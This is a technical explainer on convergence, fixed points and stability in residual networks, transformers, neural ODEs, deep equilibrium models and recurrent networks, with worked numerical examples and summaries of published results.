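
### One rule or many

A system is autonomous if its update depends only on the current state, and non-autonomous if the update also depends on the step number. Weight tying makes a residual network autonomous. Ordinary residual networks and transformers are non-autonomous, because every layer has its own F_l.

Many convergence results assume a single rule and fail when the rule changes between layers. Suppose the state is one number, odd layers halve it, and even layers halve it and add 1. Repeating the odd layer moves every state toward 0, and repeating the even layer moves every state toward 2. If the layers alternate, the state approaches a cycle between 2/3 and 4/3. Any two starting states still converge to each other, since each layer halves the gap between them. A non-autonomous system can therefore lose its dependence on the starting state without settling to a fixed value.

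We can't fix this by adding layers after the last one, because the result depends on which layers we add. If they add nothing to the state, every network converges immediately. If they repeat the last block, the state may blow up, as it did in ResNet-110.

### Measures for a finite number of layers

Contraction is a property that can be defined for a single layer. A residual block turns a small disturbance δ in its input into (I + J_F)δ, where J_F is the Jacobian of the block's update and the identity matrix I comes from the skip path. The block contracts near a given state if this matrix shortens every nonzero δ. This means that the matrix's largest singular value, the maximum factor by which it stretches any vector, is below 1.

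For a run of K layers, we multiply the layer Jacobians together and take the average growth rate of the worst disturbance, called the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

Λ = (1/K) · log σ_max(J_(K−1) ⋯ J_1 J_0)

Here σ_max is the largest singular value and each J is a full layer Jacobian, I + J_F. An exponent of −0.1 over 32 layers means that even the disturbance that shrinks least ends at e^(−3.2), about 4% of its original size. The largest stretch of each layer doesn't determine the exponent. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate of a disturbance and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, each has a largest stretch of 2, but together they leave every disturbance unchanged.

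The size of the updates is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of convergence. Updates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, reaching about 4.1 after 32 layers and 5.0 after 80.

### Layers as steps of a differential equation

Another way to give a finite network a limit is to treat depth as time. A differential equation x′ = f(x, t) specifies how fast a state x changes at time t. Euler's method approximates the solution in steps of length h, each of which replaces x with x + h·f(x, t). A residual block is one such step with h = 1.

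Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, used this correspondence to ask when small changes in the input stay small. For the continuous equation, they require that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f have no positive real part and that the weights change slowly with depth. A discrete example shows why the second condition matters. Let one layer turn (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another turn it into (0, 2x). All the eigenvalues of both layers are zero, and repeating either layer gives (0, 0) after two steps. Alternating them, starting with the first, gives (0, 4y) after two steps and (0, 16y) after four, and the output keeps growing by a factor of four every two steps.

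Haber and Ruthotto also compared three networks, each with ten identical layers and a state of two numbers. In the first, two nearby starting states moved off in opposite directions. In the second, every state moved towards the origin. The third rotated the states and kept the distances between them. The second network is stable, but they regard it as a poor basis for learning because it erases the differences between inputs, the problem Liao and Poggio had raised about a single fixed point.

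*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) defines its model as a differential equation. A neural network supplies the derivative, and a numerical solver computes the state at a chosen end time, taking as many steps as each input needs. The state can still be changing when the solver stops.

Adding layers can therefore mean taking more and smaller steps over the same span of time, which brings a residual network closer to the equation's state at the end time. It can also mean taking more steps of the same size, which runs the process for longer, and only this could bring the state to a fixed point.

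### A smooth flow never merges two states

If f is smooth, the state at any moment determines the whole path, both forwards and backwards in time, so paths from different starting states never meet. Under x′ = −x, for example, the gap between two states shrinks to e^(−t) of its original size, which is about 5% at t = 3, but it never reaches zero. A single residual layer with F(x) = −x closes the gap completely because it sends every state to 0.

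The remaining gap depends heavily on the number of Euler steps. The table shows this gap when a network covers the same 3 units of time in N equal layers.

| Layers | Step length | Gap left, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 200%, with the two states in reversed order |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| continuous | – | 5.0% |

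The three-layer network reaches the fixed point exactly, which the equation's solution never does, and the one-layer network moves away from the fixed point. With few layers, a network's behaviour depends as much on the step length as on the equation.

In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) showed how this restriction limits what a model can learn. They trained a neural differential equation to send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The paths would have to cross, so the model sent both inputs to 0, the best compromise under squared error. A residual layer with F(x) = −2x solves the task in one step. A neural differential equation also can't separate a disc from a ring around it, although it can approximate the separation by squeezing the disc through gaps between training points. Adding dimensions to the state lets the flow lift the disc out of the ring instead. With parameter counts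 held equal, the added dimensions raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.7% to 60.6%.

Refinement can still be useful under this restriction, because a classifier only needs the states of different dog photographs to end up on the same side of a boundary, not at the same point.

### When does a trained network follow its equation?

Differential equations can interpolate the layers of a residual network of any depth, but the network's states may be far from the equations' solutions. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, scaled each update by 1/N in a network with N layers and bounded the distance between the states and the solutions. The bound shrinks as 1/N only if neighbouring layers compute similar functions.

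In one counterexample, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each of the N layers adds the square of its weight, divided by N. The network adds 1 in total. A differential equation that interpolates linearly between these weights adds only 1/3, because its weight passes through 0 between every pair of layers. Adding layers does not shrink this gap. In a 300-layer network trained on the one-dimensional function x²/2, the paths through the layers were smooth, but they crossed when the target was −x²/2.

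Sander and colleagues also proved a convergence result for networks with linear updates. If the initial loss is small and the weights of neighbouring layers start out close together, gradient descent keeps them close, and the network approaches a differential equation as N grows. The limiting weights can still vary with depth, so the limiting equation is generally non-autonomous. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (Massaroli, 2020) likewise treats depth-varying parameters as necessary for the true deep limit.

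The evidence from real image classifiers is mixed. Sander and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four tied blocks per stage, reaching about 95.25% accuracy, then copied the weights into deeper networks. Accuracy stayed above 94.5%, as expected if the extra layers take smaller steps along the same flow. But training an ordinary ResNet-101 on ImageNet failed when they ran the 23 blocks of its third stage backwards to recover earlier states. This method requires small updates but doesn't require neighbouring layers to be similar, so the failure suggests that 23 steps were too few to closely match any smooth flow. Scaling the updates by 1/N did not reduce ResNet-101's accuracy, so a network can have the equation's form without following its solution.

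### The growing length of the residual stream

Transformers usually normalize each layer's input but not the running state. The state's norm tends to grow as updates accumulate, which can look like convergence.

Suppose the state starts with length 1, and each layer adds an update of length 1 perpendicular to everything before it. The first update turns the state by 45 degrees. The 32nd turns it by only about 10 degrees, because the state has grown to length √32. The updates don't pull the state towards any particular direction, and if we quadruple the number of layers, its final direction changes by about 60 degrees. Smaller turns in later layers are therefore weak evidence of convergence, although growth in the state's length can't by itself explain the abrupt mid-depth drop in update size that Csordás and colleagues found.

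Normalization also prevents a transformer layer from contracting in the strict sense. If we make the state 1% longer, the normalized input stays the same (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so the update stays the same and the skip path carries the extra length forward in full. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes this mechanism. The final normalization removes the extra length from the output, so the prediction only requires the state's direction to converge.

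Some transformers, including Leela, normalize the state after each addition instead. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that in such networks, the part of a small disturbance's effect that passes only through the normalizations decays geometrically with depth. The bound doesn't cover the parts that pass through attention, so it doesn't prove that the whole network contracts.

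### How much do trained layers stretch a disturbance?

Measurements of layer Jacobians mostly suggest that layers are not contractive. *No Free Swap* (2026) estimated the Jacobians' norms from ten prompts per layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm fell from 1.82 at layer 1 to 0.75 at layer 20, which the paper calls approximately contractive. In Pythia-410M, it rose from about 1.0 at layer 12 to 12.3 at layer 23. These are probably norms of J_F, the Jacobian of the update alone, since the norm for a full layer that normalizes its input can't be below 1. If so, a norm of 0.75 would still allow the full layer to stretch some disturbances by a factor of up to 1.75.

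Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, followed full layers through training in two small Pythia models. He divided each layer's largest stretch by the growth in the state's length and averaged the logarithms over layers. In the 6-layer model, this average rose from 0.75 to 2.32, so the typical largest stretch, relative to that growth, went from about 2-fold to about 10-fold. The 12-layer model changed similarly. If training taught layers to pull states towards an attractor, we would expect at least this largest stretch to shrink.

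The exponent for the whole network rose much less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model. Consecutive layers increasingly stretched different directions, as in the doubling and halving example. The worst disturbance still grew several hundredfold over six layers. But Farid used 16-token contexts and eight prompts, and the pattern may differ in larger models.

The worst direction also behaves differently from a typical one. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports the exact Jacobians of three larger models, which have some expanding directions at every depth. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 17–30% of the eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1. The product of the Jacobians over all 32 layers had an effective rank of about 7, out of 4,096, so about seven ways of disturbing an early state account for most of the change at the end. In OLMo,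 effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it, so training produces much of the narrowing.

Such narrowing could help explain why the final state barely changes across a range of disturbances, as Janiak and colleagues found. But effective rank measures only how much a network stretches some directions relative to others, so it can be low even when no disturbance shrinks. If a network stretched one direction 1,000-fold and doubled the other 4,095, its effective rank would be about 1.2.

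Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the skip path accounts for more of the layer Jacobian in later layers. A layer whose Jacobian is close to the identity passes a disturbance on almost unchanged instead of correcting it. If the state moves little in such layers, that may be because the layers do little, not because the state has reached a point it would return to after a disturbance.

### Tokens that cluster as depth grows

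Some of the most complete convergence theorems for transformers concern an idealized model. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat the tokens as particles and let depth run to infinity:

x_i′ = Σ_j P_ij V x_j

Here x_i is the state of token i, P_ij is the attention that token i gives to token j, and V is the value matrix, which transforms the token states that attention combines. The same weights apply at all times. The model has a single attention head and no MLPs or layer normalization.

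The limit depends on V. If V is the identity, token lengths typically grow exponentially. After dividing out that growth, the tokens approach the boundary of a convex polytope, and for almost all starting states they approach its corners, which are usually far fewer than the tokens. If V has a single largest positive eigenvalue, each token approaches one of at most three parallel hyperplanes. If V is minus the identity, all tokens collapse to the origin. The positions of the clusters depend on the starting tokens, so the limit can keep information about the input.

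The limit depends on the assumptions. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) identifies conditions under which all tokens end in one cluster, and its simulations show a long earlier phase with several clusters. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) allows random weights, as at the start of training, and proves that the randomness prevents the collapse to one cluster. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) studies tokens that attend only to earlier ones, with dynamics that vary with depth. In this setting, the last token keeps realigning at arbitrarily large depths, even after the others have stabilized.

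Farid tested the clustering prediction on GPT-2 using a measure based on the average of the tokens' directions, which is 1 when all the states point the same way and near 0 when they are scattered. With random weights, this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, showing no clear progress towards a cluster.

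Training seems unlikely to favour complete clustering, because if every token reached the same state, the model would predict the same next token at every position. A Hopfield network's answer is the state it converges to, but in this model of attention the useful states would come before convergence.

### Which claims make sense at fixed depth?

In an ordinary network, we can determine whether two starting states are closer after L layers than before, or whether the later layers shrink a particular disturbance. We can also ask which inputs lead to the same output after exactly L layers. Farid describes work by Storm and colleagues on trained classifiers, in which disturbances grow most along ridges that separate the classes. These ridges are a finite-depth counterpart to the boundaries between basins of attraction, but they don't show that states on either side would stay apart if the network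 continued past layer L.

"The state approaches its final value" also makes sense, but every network satisfies it in some form, because the last state is zero distance from itself. The claim is more informative if the target comes from outside the network, such as the correct answer. Similarly, a number that falls along one path doesn't show convergence, since the number of layers remaining falls at every step of any network. An energy is informative only if it depends on the state alone and falls from every starting state in some region.

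We can only say that an ordinary forward pass has reached an attractor, or would converge at some rate, if we specify what layer L + 1 does. Saying that networks converge as depth grows requires a rule for choosing the weights at each depth. Weight tying supplies both, since every layer applies the same block. We can then apply the block more times or solve for its fixed point directly.

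## What do networks compute whose output is defined as a fixed point?

Designers of weight-tied networks usually choose the number of repetitions in advance and read the output wherever the state happens to be. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, instead made the end state itself the output. A deep equilibrium model has one block f, which takes a state z and the input x, and its output is a fixed point of that block:

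z = f(z, x).

The idea came from running trained weight-tied networks for more layers than usual. In a convolutional text model and a transformer with one repeated block, the state tended to approach a fixed point, although the transformer's state often oscillated around it. Bai and colleagues therefore stopped repeating the block and solved for the fixed point directly.

### Repeating a block and solving its equation

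A root-finding algorithm looks for a state z where g(z) = f(z, x) − z is zero. Newton's method uses the slope of g to estimate where g crosses zero. For a state with thousands of numbers, the slope is a huge matrix, so Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which approximates the inverse of that matrix from the changes between successive steps.

For example, the block f(z, x) = 0.5z + x has a single number, z, as its state. If x = 1 and z starts at 0, applying the block repeatedly gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Each application halves the distance to the fixed point, 2.

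If we change 0.5 to 1.5, the equation z = 1.5z + 1 still has a solution, −2, but applying the block repeatedly moves the state away from it. Starting from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and even starting from −1.9 gives −1.85, −1.775 and −1.6625. Broyden's method, starting from 0, reaches −2 in two steps. The first step applies the block and lands on 1. Between those two states, g, the block's output minus its input, rises from 1 to 1.5. The second step extends the line through these two values back to where g is zero.

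A fixed-point output need not be an attractor, meaning a state that nearby states approach under repeated updates. Repeating the block converges to −2 only if we start at −2, while Newton's method converges to it from any starting number. If an equilibrium model recovers from disturbances in an experiment, the recovery may therefore come from the solver and not from the block.

### Training through the solution

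Ordinary training stores the state after every layer so that it can carry the gradient back through them. An equilibrium model needs only to know how the solution moves when something in the equation changes. In the first example, differentiating both sides of z = 0.5z + x with respect to x gives

dz/dx = 0.5 · dz/dx + 1, so dz/dx = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

Three ordinary layers would give a gradient of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and adding layers brings this sum closer to 2. For a general block with weights θ, the implicit function theorem gives

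dz/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to the state, taken at the fixed point. The formula doesn't depend on the solver's path, so training stores only the final state, the input and the weights. It also avoids computing the inverse. If v is the gradient of the loss at the fixed point, the backward pass solves u = uJ + v for u, which is a second fixed-point equation, but a linear one.

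This gradient is exact only at an exact solution. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) notes that a good approximation needs a small tolerance and many solver steps, and lists several substitutes that need less computation. The simplest substitute sets u = v and skips the second equation. In the example with slope 0.5, this gives a gradient of 1, which has the right sign but is half the true size. With slope 1.5, the true gradient is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2, but the shortcut still gives +1, so training would adjust the model in the wrong direction.

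Repetition has the same problem. Repeating the second block three times from a state of 0 gives 4.75x, but its fixed point is −2x. If we trained this block by solving for its fixed point and then ran it by repetition, it would compute a different function.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

The table shows the block f(z, x) = az + x for several values of a, starting from z = 0 with x = 1. Here the fixed point and its gradient with respect to x both equal 1/(1 − a).

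| Slope a | Fixed point and gradient | Repetitions that remove 99.9% of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 |
| 1 | none | – |
| 1.5 | −2 | repetition moves away |
| −3 | 0.25 | repetition moves away, switching sides |

The simplest condition that guarantees a fixed point is contraction, meaning that f brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, f then has exactly one fixed point, and applying f repeatedly converges to it from any starting state. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) relies on this condition and warns that the gradient may become unbounded as the slope approaches 1, which the third row also suggests.

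A weaker condition is enough for local stability. If the spectral radius of the Jacobian J, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1 at a fixed point, then applying the layer repeatedly from a nearby starting point converges to it. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) argues against always requiring even this, because it could limit what the model can represent and a strong solver can find fixed points without it.

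*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) parameterizes the block's weights so that a unique fixed point must exist. An operator F is strongly monotone if, for any two states p and q,

(F(p) − F(q)) · (p − q) ≥ m‖p − q‖²

for some positive m. In the one-number example, F(z) = z − az − x, which satisfies this whenever a is below 1. The condition therefore allows a = −3, even though that block triples every distance. Repetition fails there, but smaller steps work. Moving by −0.2 times F(z) = 4z − 1 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, close to the fixed point at 0.25. For the full networks, *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) explains that established splitting algorithms converge at a steady geometric rate under strong monotonicity.

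Such guarantees restrict the layer's design. Bai and colleagues (2021) instead add a penalty to the training loss that discourages large Jacobians without ruling them out. The penalty uses the squared Frobenius norm of J (the sum of its squared entries), estimated with a random vector. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral radius, so keeping it small keeps the spectral radius small too.

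### What solving costs

The 2019 experiments compared equilibrium transformers with Transformer-XL, a strong language model at the time, on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 110 million | 23.6 | 9.0 GB |
| Equilibrium transformer | 110 million | 23.2 | 3.7 GB |
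| Small Transformer-XL, 16 tied layers | 138 million | 34.9 | 6.8 GB |
| Small equilibrium transformer | 138 million | 32.4 | 1.1 GB |

The comparison between the small models is cleaner, because both repeat one block and have the same number of parameters. Solving for the fixed point gave a better result than stopping after 16 repetitions. The largest Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, scored 18.7, better than all four.

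The equilibrium transformer saved memory but took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer, and 1.8 times as long to run. The number of solver steps also rose during training. Bai and colleagues suggested that training enlarges the Jacobian, which makes the fixed point harder to find. The 2021 paper describes this tendency as the model learning to be "deeper". The number of steps also depends on how hard the input is, according to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026).

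With the Jacobian penalty, the WikiText-103 model needed 12 evaluations of its block instead of 30, and training time fell from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of Transformer-XL. Perplexity rose from 24.0 to 24.9. Stopping the unpenalized model after 12 evaluations raised perplexity to 29.2, so most of the benefit came from a block whose fixed point was easier to find. The penalty also stabilized a version that normalizes only the input to each sublayer, which otherwise diverged during training. Bai and colleagues say that the penalty reduces the growing instability but does not eliminate it, and too strong a penalty lowers accuracy.

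Reaching the fixed point is not always worth the computation. In image tasks, *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that ordinary weight-tied networks run for a finite number of steps could be more accurate than equilibrium models while using less computation.

### A fixed point without refinement

The equation z = f(z, x) implies little about refinement. A theorem in the 2019 paper shows that any network with L different layers can be rewritten as one repeated block with a wider state. The state has a slot for each layer's output, and the block computes each slot from the one before it.

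For the constant-adding network from the square-root example, the rewritten state has three slots:

(w₁, w₂, w₃) → (x + 0.5, w₁ − 0.08333, w₂ − 0.00245).

Starting from zeros with x = 1, the third slot is −0.00245 after one repetition, −0.08578 after two and 1.41422 after three, and further repetitions change nothing. Each repetition sets one more slot to its final value, so the process is stable and reaches the same point from any start. But the answer is right only for x near 1, and the third slot doesn't hold even a rough answer until the third repetition.

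A network with a unique, stable fixed point therefore corrects errors in its state, but the state isn't necessarily an improving estimate, and the fixed point isn't necessarily right. Bai and colleagues' models use dense weights instead of this construction, so they may well refine an estimate, but defining the output as a fixed point doesn't guarantee that they do.

### When does a fixed point minimize an energy?

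The block's update is F(z) = f(z, x) − z, which is zero at a fixed point. The link to optimization is strongest when this update is the negative gradient of some energy E, so that F = −∇E. The Jacobian of F then contains the second derivatives of E with their signs reversed. This matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the effect of entry i of the state on the update of entry j must equal the effect of entry j on the update of entry i.

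Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, a suitable E exists. *Differential equations as models of deep neural networks* (2019) shows that this E never rises along the continuous flow z′ = F(z) as long as the parameters don't change with time. That condition excludes ordinary residual networks, whose parameters differ between layers. With discrete steps, E can also rise if a step is too long.

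Under the update F(a, b) = (−a − b, a − b), the state spirals in to (0, 0). The Jacobian isn't symmetric, because b pushes a down while a pushes b up, so F can't be the negative gradient of any energy. If it were, the energy would fall all the way around a circle centered on the origin, since F has a counterclockwise component everywhere on the circle, and yet it would have to end at its starting value. If we remove the inward pull, leaving (−b, a), the state circles forever. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) uses such a flow to show that fixed points are a broader notion than minima.

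An equilibrium model generally has no such energy because nothing in its training makes the Jacobian symmetric. In a language model, earlier tokens influence the updates of later ones but not the reverse, so the Jacobian can't be symmetric unless no token influences another.

An update whose Jacobian isn't symmetric can't follow the gradient of an energy exactly, but it can still have an energy in the looser sense of a quantity that never rises. In the spiral, a² + b² falls at every moment. Montanari and colleagues show that the update of a Hopfield network with symmetric connections follows the gradient of an energy, except that each neuron's component is rescaled by its own positive factor. The network therefore still descends the energy, even though the Jacobian of the rescaled update generally isn't symmetric. With asymmetric connections an energy may not exist, but they give a condition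 on the weights that guarantees a single equilibrium, which the network reaches from any starting state.

One can also define an energy after the fact. Every fixed point minimizes ½‖f(z, x) − z‖², which is zero there and positive everywhere else. But the block doesn't generally move along its gradient, and this energy measures only how well the state solves the network's own equation. An energy helps explain what the network is optimizing only if low values mean better answers by some other standard.

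### Architectures that start from an energy

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes iterative refinement of a candidate answer as one way to minimize an energy that scores possible solutions. Some architectures literally refine their answers by minimizing such an energy.

In a modern Hopfield network, the state z moves to a weighted average of stored patterns, where a softmax gives more weight to patterns that resemble z. This has the same form as attention, and each update is one full gradient step on the energy

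E(z) = ½‖z‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β p_i · z),

where the p_i are the patterns and β sets how sharply the softmax prefers the closest one. With two patterns, 1 and −1, and β = 2, the update simplifies to z → tanh(2z). A start at 0.1 leads to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and the state settles at 0.9575, while the energy falls from −0.35 to −0.51. A start at −0.1 leads to −0.9575.

A third fixed point lies at 0, where the energy has a maximum. Repetition moves the state away from it, but a root-finder that starts at 0, as the 2019 equilibrium models do, would stop there immediately. So even with a symmetric Jacobian, a fixed point is a minimum only if the energy curves upward there.

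Attention in an ordinary transformer lacks this guarantee because it uses separate matrices for matching patterns and for copying their content, and because both the weights and the other tokens' states change from layer to layer. The Energy Transformer (2023) defines one energy for all the tokens together and repeats a block whose update is the gradient of that energy. Tokens must therefore influence each other in both directions, which suits filling in missing parts of an image better than predicting the next word.

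In Energy-Based Transformers (2025), a transformer reads the input together with a candidate prediction and outputs a single number, the energy. The model starts from a random candidate and refines it with a few steps of gradient descent on the energy. The update's Jacobian is automatically symmetric because the update is the gradient of a scalar. But the refinement acts on the candidate, not on the states inside the transformer, and every step requires a forward and a backward pass. The few steps may also stop short of the minimum.

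### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, returned to the equilibrium approach without an energy. Their Attractor Models have two parts. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, proposes an output vector y₀ for each token. A smaller attractor module A then refines the proposal until it satisfies

y = A(y, y₀).

The solver is Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to converge in fewer steps than applying A repeatedly. It stops when applying A again changes y by less than a small tolerance, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The proposal y₀ is an input to every step. In a 60-million-parameter model, 12.4% of validation tokens converged when the module used y₀ only as a starting point, compared with 99.7% in the full design.

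The first proposal and the fixed point are both output vectors, so the model's unembedding can decode either one. On validation text, the 770-million-parameter Attractor Model had a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 13.08 for a transformer of the same size and 12.49 for Parcae, a language model that loops its middle layers. A 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens had a slightly better perplexity, 11.95, but did worse on a set of downstream tasks. Training the Attractor Model took 25–31% less computation than training Parcae.

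During training, the backbone's proposal moved close to the fixed point, which Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call equilibrium internalization. In the trained language models, decoding the proposal without running the solver gave nearly the same quality as the full procedure, and at 140 million parameters it matched or beat Parcae after eight loops. The largest model has 35 layers in its backbone and two in its attractor module, so without the solver it is an ordinary feedforward transformer. In that case, the gain comes from the solver's effect on training, not from refinement at inference.

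They argue that such a shift should happen because the backbone has more capacity and its proposal lies in the same space as the answer, but the equation doesn't require it. If the module were A(y, y₀) = 0.5y + 0.5y₀ + c, with c a constant vector, the fixed point would be y₀ + 2c, and training could reach a good output while the proposal stayed 2c away. The internalization is an experimental result, so far shown only in these language models.

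They also argue that equilibrium training keeps the block stable, because the gradient contains (I − J)⁻¹, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. But a block can also become unstable when an eigenvalue passes −1, where the inverse stays small. The two smaller language models were trained with the shortcut u = v, which drops the inverse, so the inverse can't be what kept those models convergent.

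The clearest evidence that the solver is useful comes from puzzles. Small models trained on about 1,000 examples each of Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard had to produce the whole solution at once. The other models in the table, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), are also recursive.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
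| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

The Attractor Model does worse than TRM at 7 million parameters, so its advantage depends on model size. Its margin on Sudoku also depends on which TRM result we use, since Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite 87.4% from the TRM paper. TRM's complete failure at 27 million parameters may be due more to unstable training than to a limit on what a recursive model of that size can do.

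These puzzle models have no backbone, and they train in several rounds, with the solver starting each round from the state the previous one reached. The internalization result therefore doesn't extend to them, and the repeated computation still has to find the solution at inference. Whether it would find the same solution from a different starting state (path independence) and whether a settled state is a good signal to stop are separate questions about running a recurrent network for longer.

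## Does running a recurrent network for longer solve harder problems?

A network that repeats one block can take more steps at test time than in training, with no new weights. If each step improves the state, the extra steps should help on problems harder than the training examples. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) tested this on several tasks, two of which later studies have reused. In the prefix-sum task, a network reads a string of bits and outputs, at each position, the parity of the bits so far, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. In the maze task, it marks the route between two points. Training uses short strings or small mazes, and testing uses longer or larger ones.

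Extra steps can also ruin an answer that was already right, which Bansal and colleagues (2022) called overthinking. To prevent this, they proposed feeding the input back in at every step. They also proposed progressive training, which starts the trained steps from a state partway through a run so that the network can't learn to depend on how many steps it has taken.

A four-bit string is enough to show the problem. The running parities of 1011 are 1101, and two simple rules can find them by repetition:

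z_i ← x_i + z_(i−1), starting from zeros

z_i ← z_i + z_(i−1), starting from the input

Here x_i is the input bit and z_i the state at position i, 1 + 1 counts as 0, and any value to the left of the string is 0.

| State after | Rule that re-reads the input | Rule that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0000 | 1011 |
| step 1 | 1011 | 1110 |
| step 2 | 1110 | 1001 |
| step 3 | 1100 | **1101** |
| step 4 | **1101** | 1011 |
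| step 5 | **1101** | 1110 |

Under the first rule, the first k positions are correct after k steps, whatever the starting state, and they stay correct. The second rule gives the correct answer after step 3, but one more step returns the state to the input, and the cycle repeats. On 32-bit strings, the second rule gives the correct answer after 31 steps and returns to the input after 32. A network that always took 31 steps on 32-bit strings in training could learn this rule perfectly and then fail if run for one extra step. It could still solve 64-bit strings, but only if it stopped after exactly 63 steps.

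The second rule receives the input only as its starting state, so its answer has to depend on that state, as in the networks that Liao and Poggio described.

### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a computation path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state, whether that is a fixed point or a repeating cycle. The update x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent because it always approaches 1, while x → x + 1 is not. Of the two parity rules, only the first is path independent.

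They hypothesize that, among models that fit the training data, path-independent ones gain more accuracy from extra steps at test time. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function is path independent, and a harder instance just needs more steps. In a weather simulation, which is path dependent, extra steps produce a forecast for a later time and don't improve the forecast for the original one.

They measure path independence with the asymptotic alignment score. For two inputs, the procedure is:

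1. Run the network on each input from the usual starting state, often all zeros, and record the two end states.
2. Swap them, so that each input starts from the other's end state, and run the network again.
3. Take the cosine between the old and new end states for each input, and average.

With the block 0.5z + x and inputs 1 and −1, the end states are 2 and −2. After the swap, the state for input 1 starts at −2 and returns to 2, and the state for input −1 starts at 2 and returns to −2, so the score is 1, the maximum.

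Besides starting each network from another problem's solution, Anil and colleagues used optimization to search for starting states that would lead it as far astray as possible. They did this on 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit strings, after training the networks on 9 × 9 mazes and 32-bit strings.

| Network | Task | Score | Accuracy | Score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
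| Path dependent | mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path independent | mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path dependent | prefix sum | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path independent | prefix sum | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

Anil and colleagues then trained many networks with different depths, learning rates, solvers and ways of computing gradients. When the networks ran for enough steps at test time, those with higher scores were more accurate. Path-independent networks generally kept improving with more steps, while path-dependent ones got worse when run for longer than in training, even on problems of the size they had trained on.

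This correlation could have a hidden common cause, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence. One version started half of the examples in each batch from random noise instead of zeros, and another varied the number of steps at random during training. Both changes raised the path-independence score and the accuracy, on strings of the training length and on longer ones. A third version added a penalty for reaching similar end states from different starts, which lowered both. The penalty may also interfere directly with giving one consistent answer, since it pushes end states apart. Still, changes in both directions moved the networks along the same trend line, which is much better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

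Some of the networks trained from random starts ran for only five steps during training. They were far from settling by then and did poorly even on strings of the training length. Given many more steps at test time, they settled and solved the task perfectly. Training had produced a good update rule that needed more than five steps to work.

A network can be path independent even if its state keeps changing. Anil and colleagues trained an equilibrium model on mazes with an approximate gradient, and on 9 × 9 mazes one more application of its block still changed the state by 11.83, compared with 1.4 for a model trained with the exact gradient formula. Yet its path-independence score was 0.96 and its accuracy 99.96%. Another network settled into different cycles under plain repetition and Broyden's method, but solved more than 99.9% of mazes with either. The readout evidently didn't depend on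 the part of the state that was still changing.

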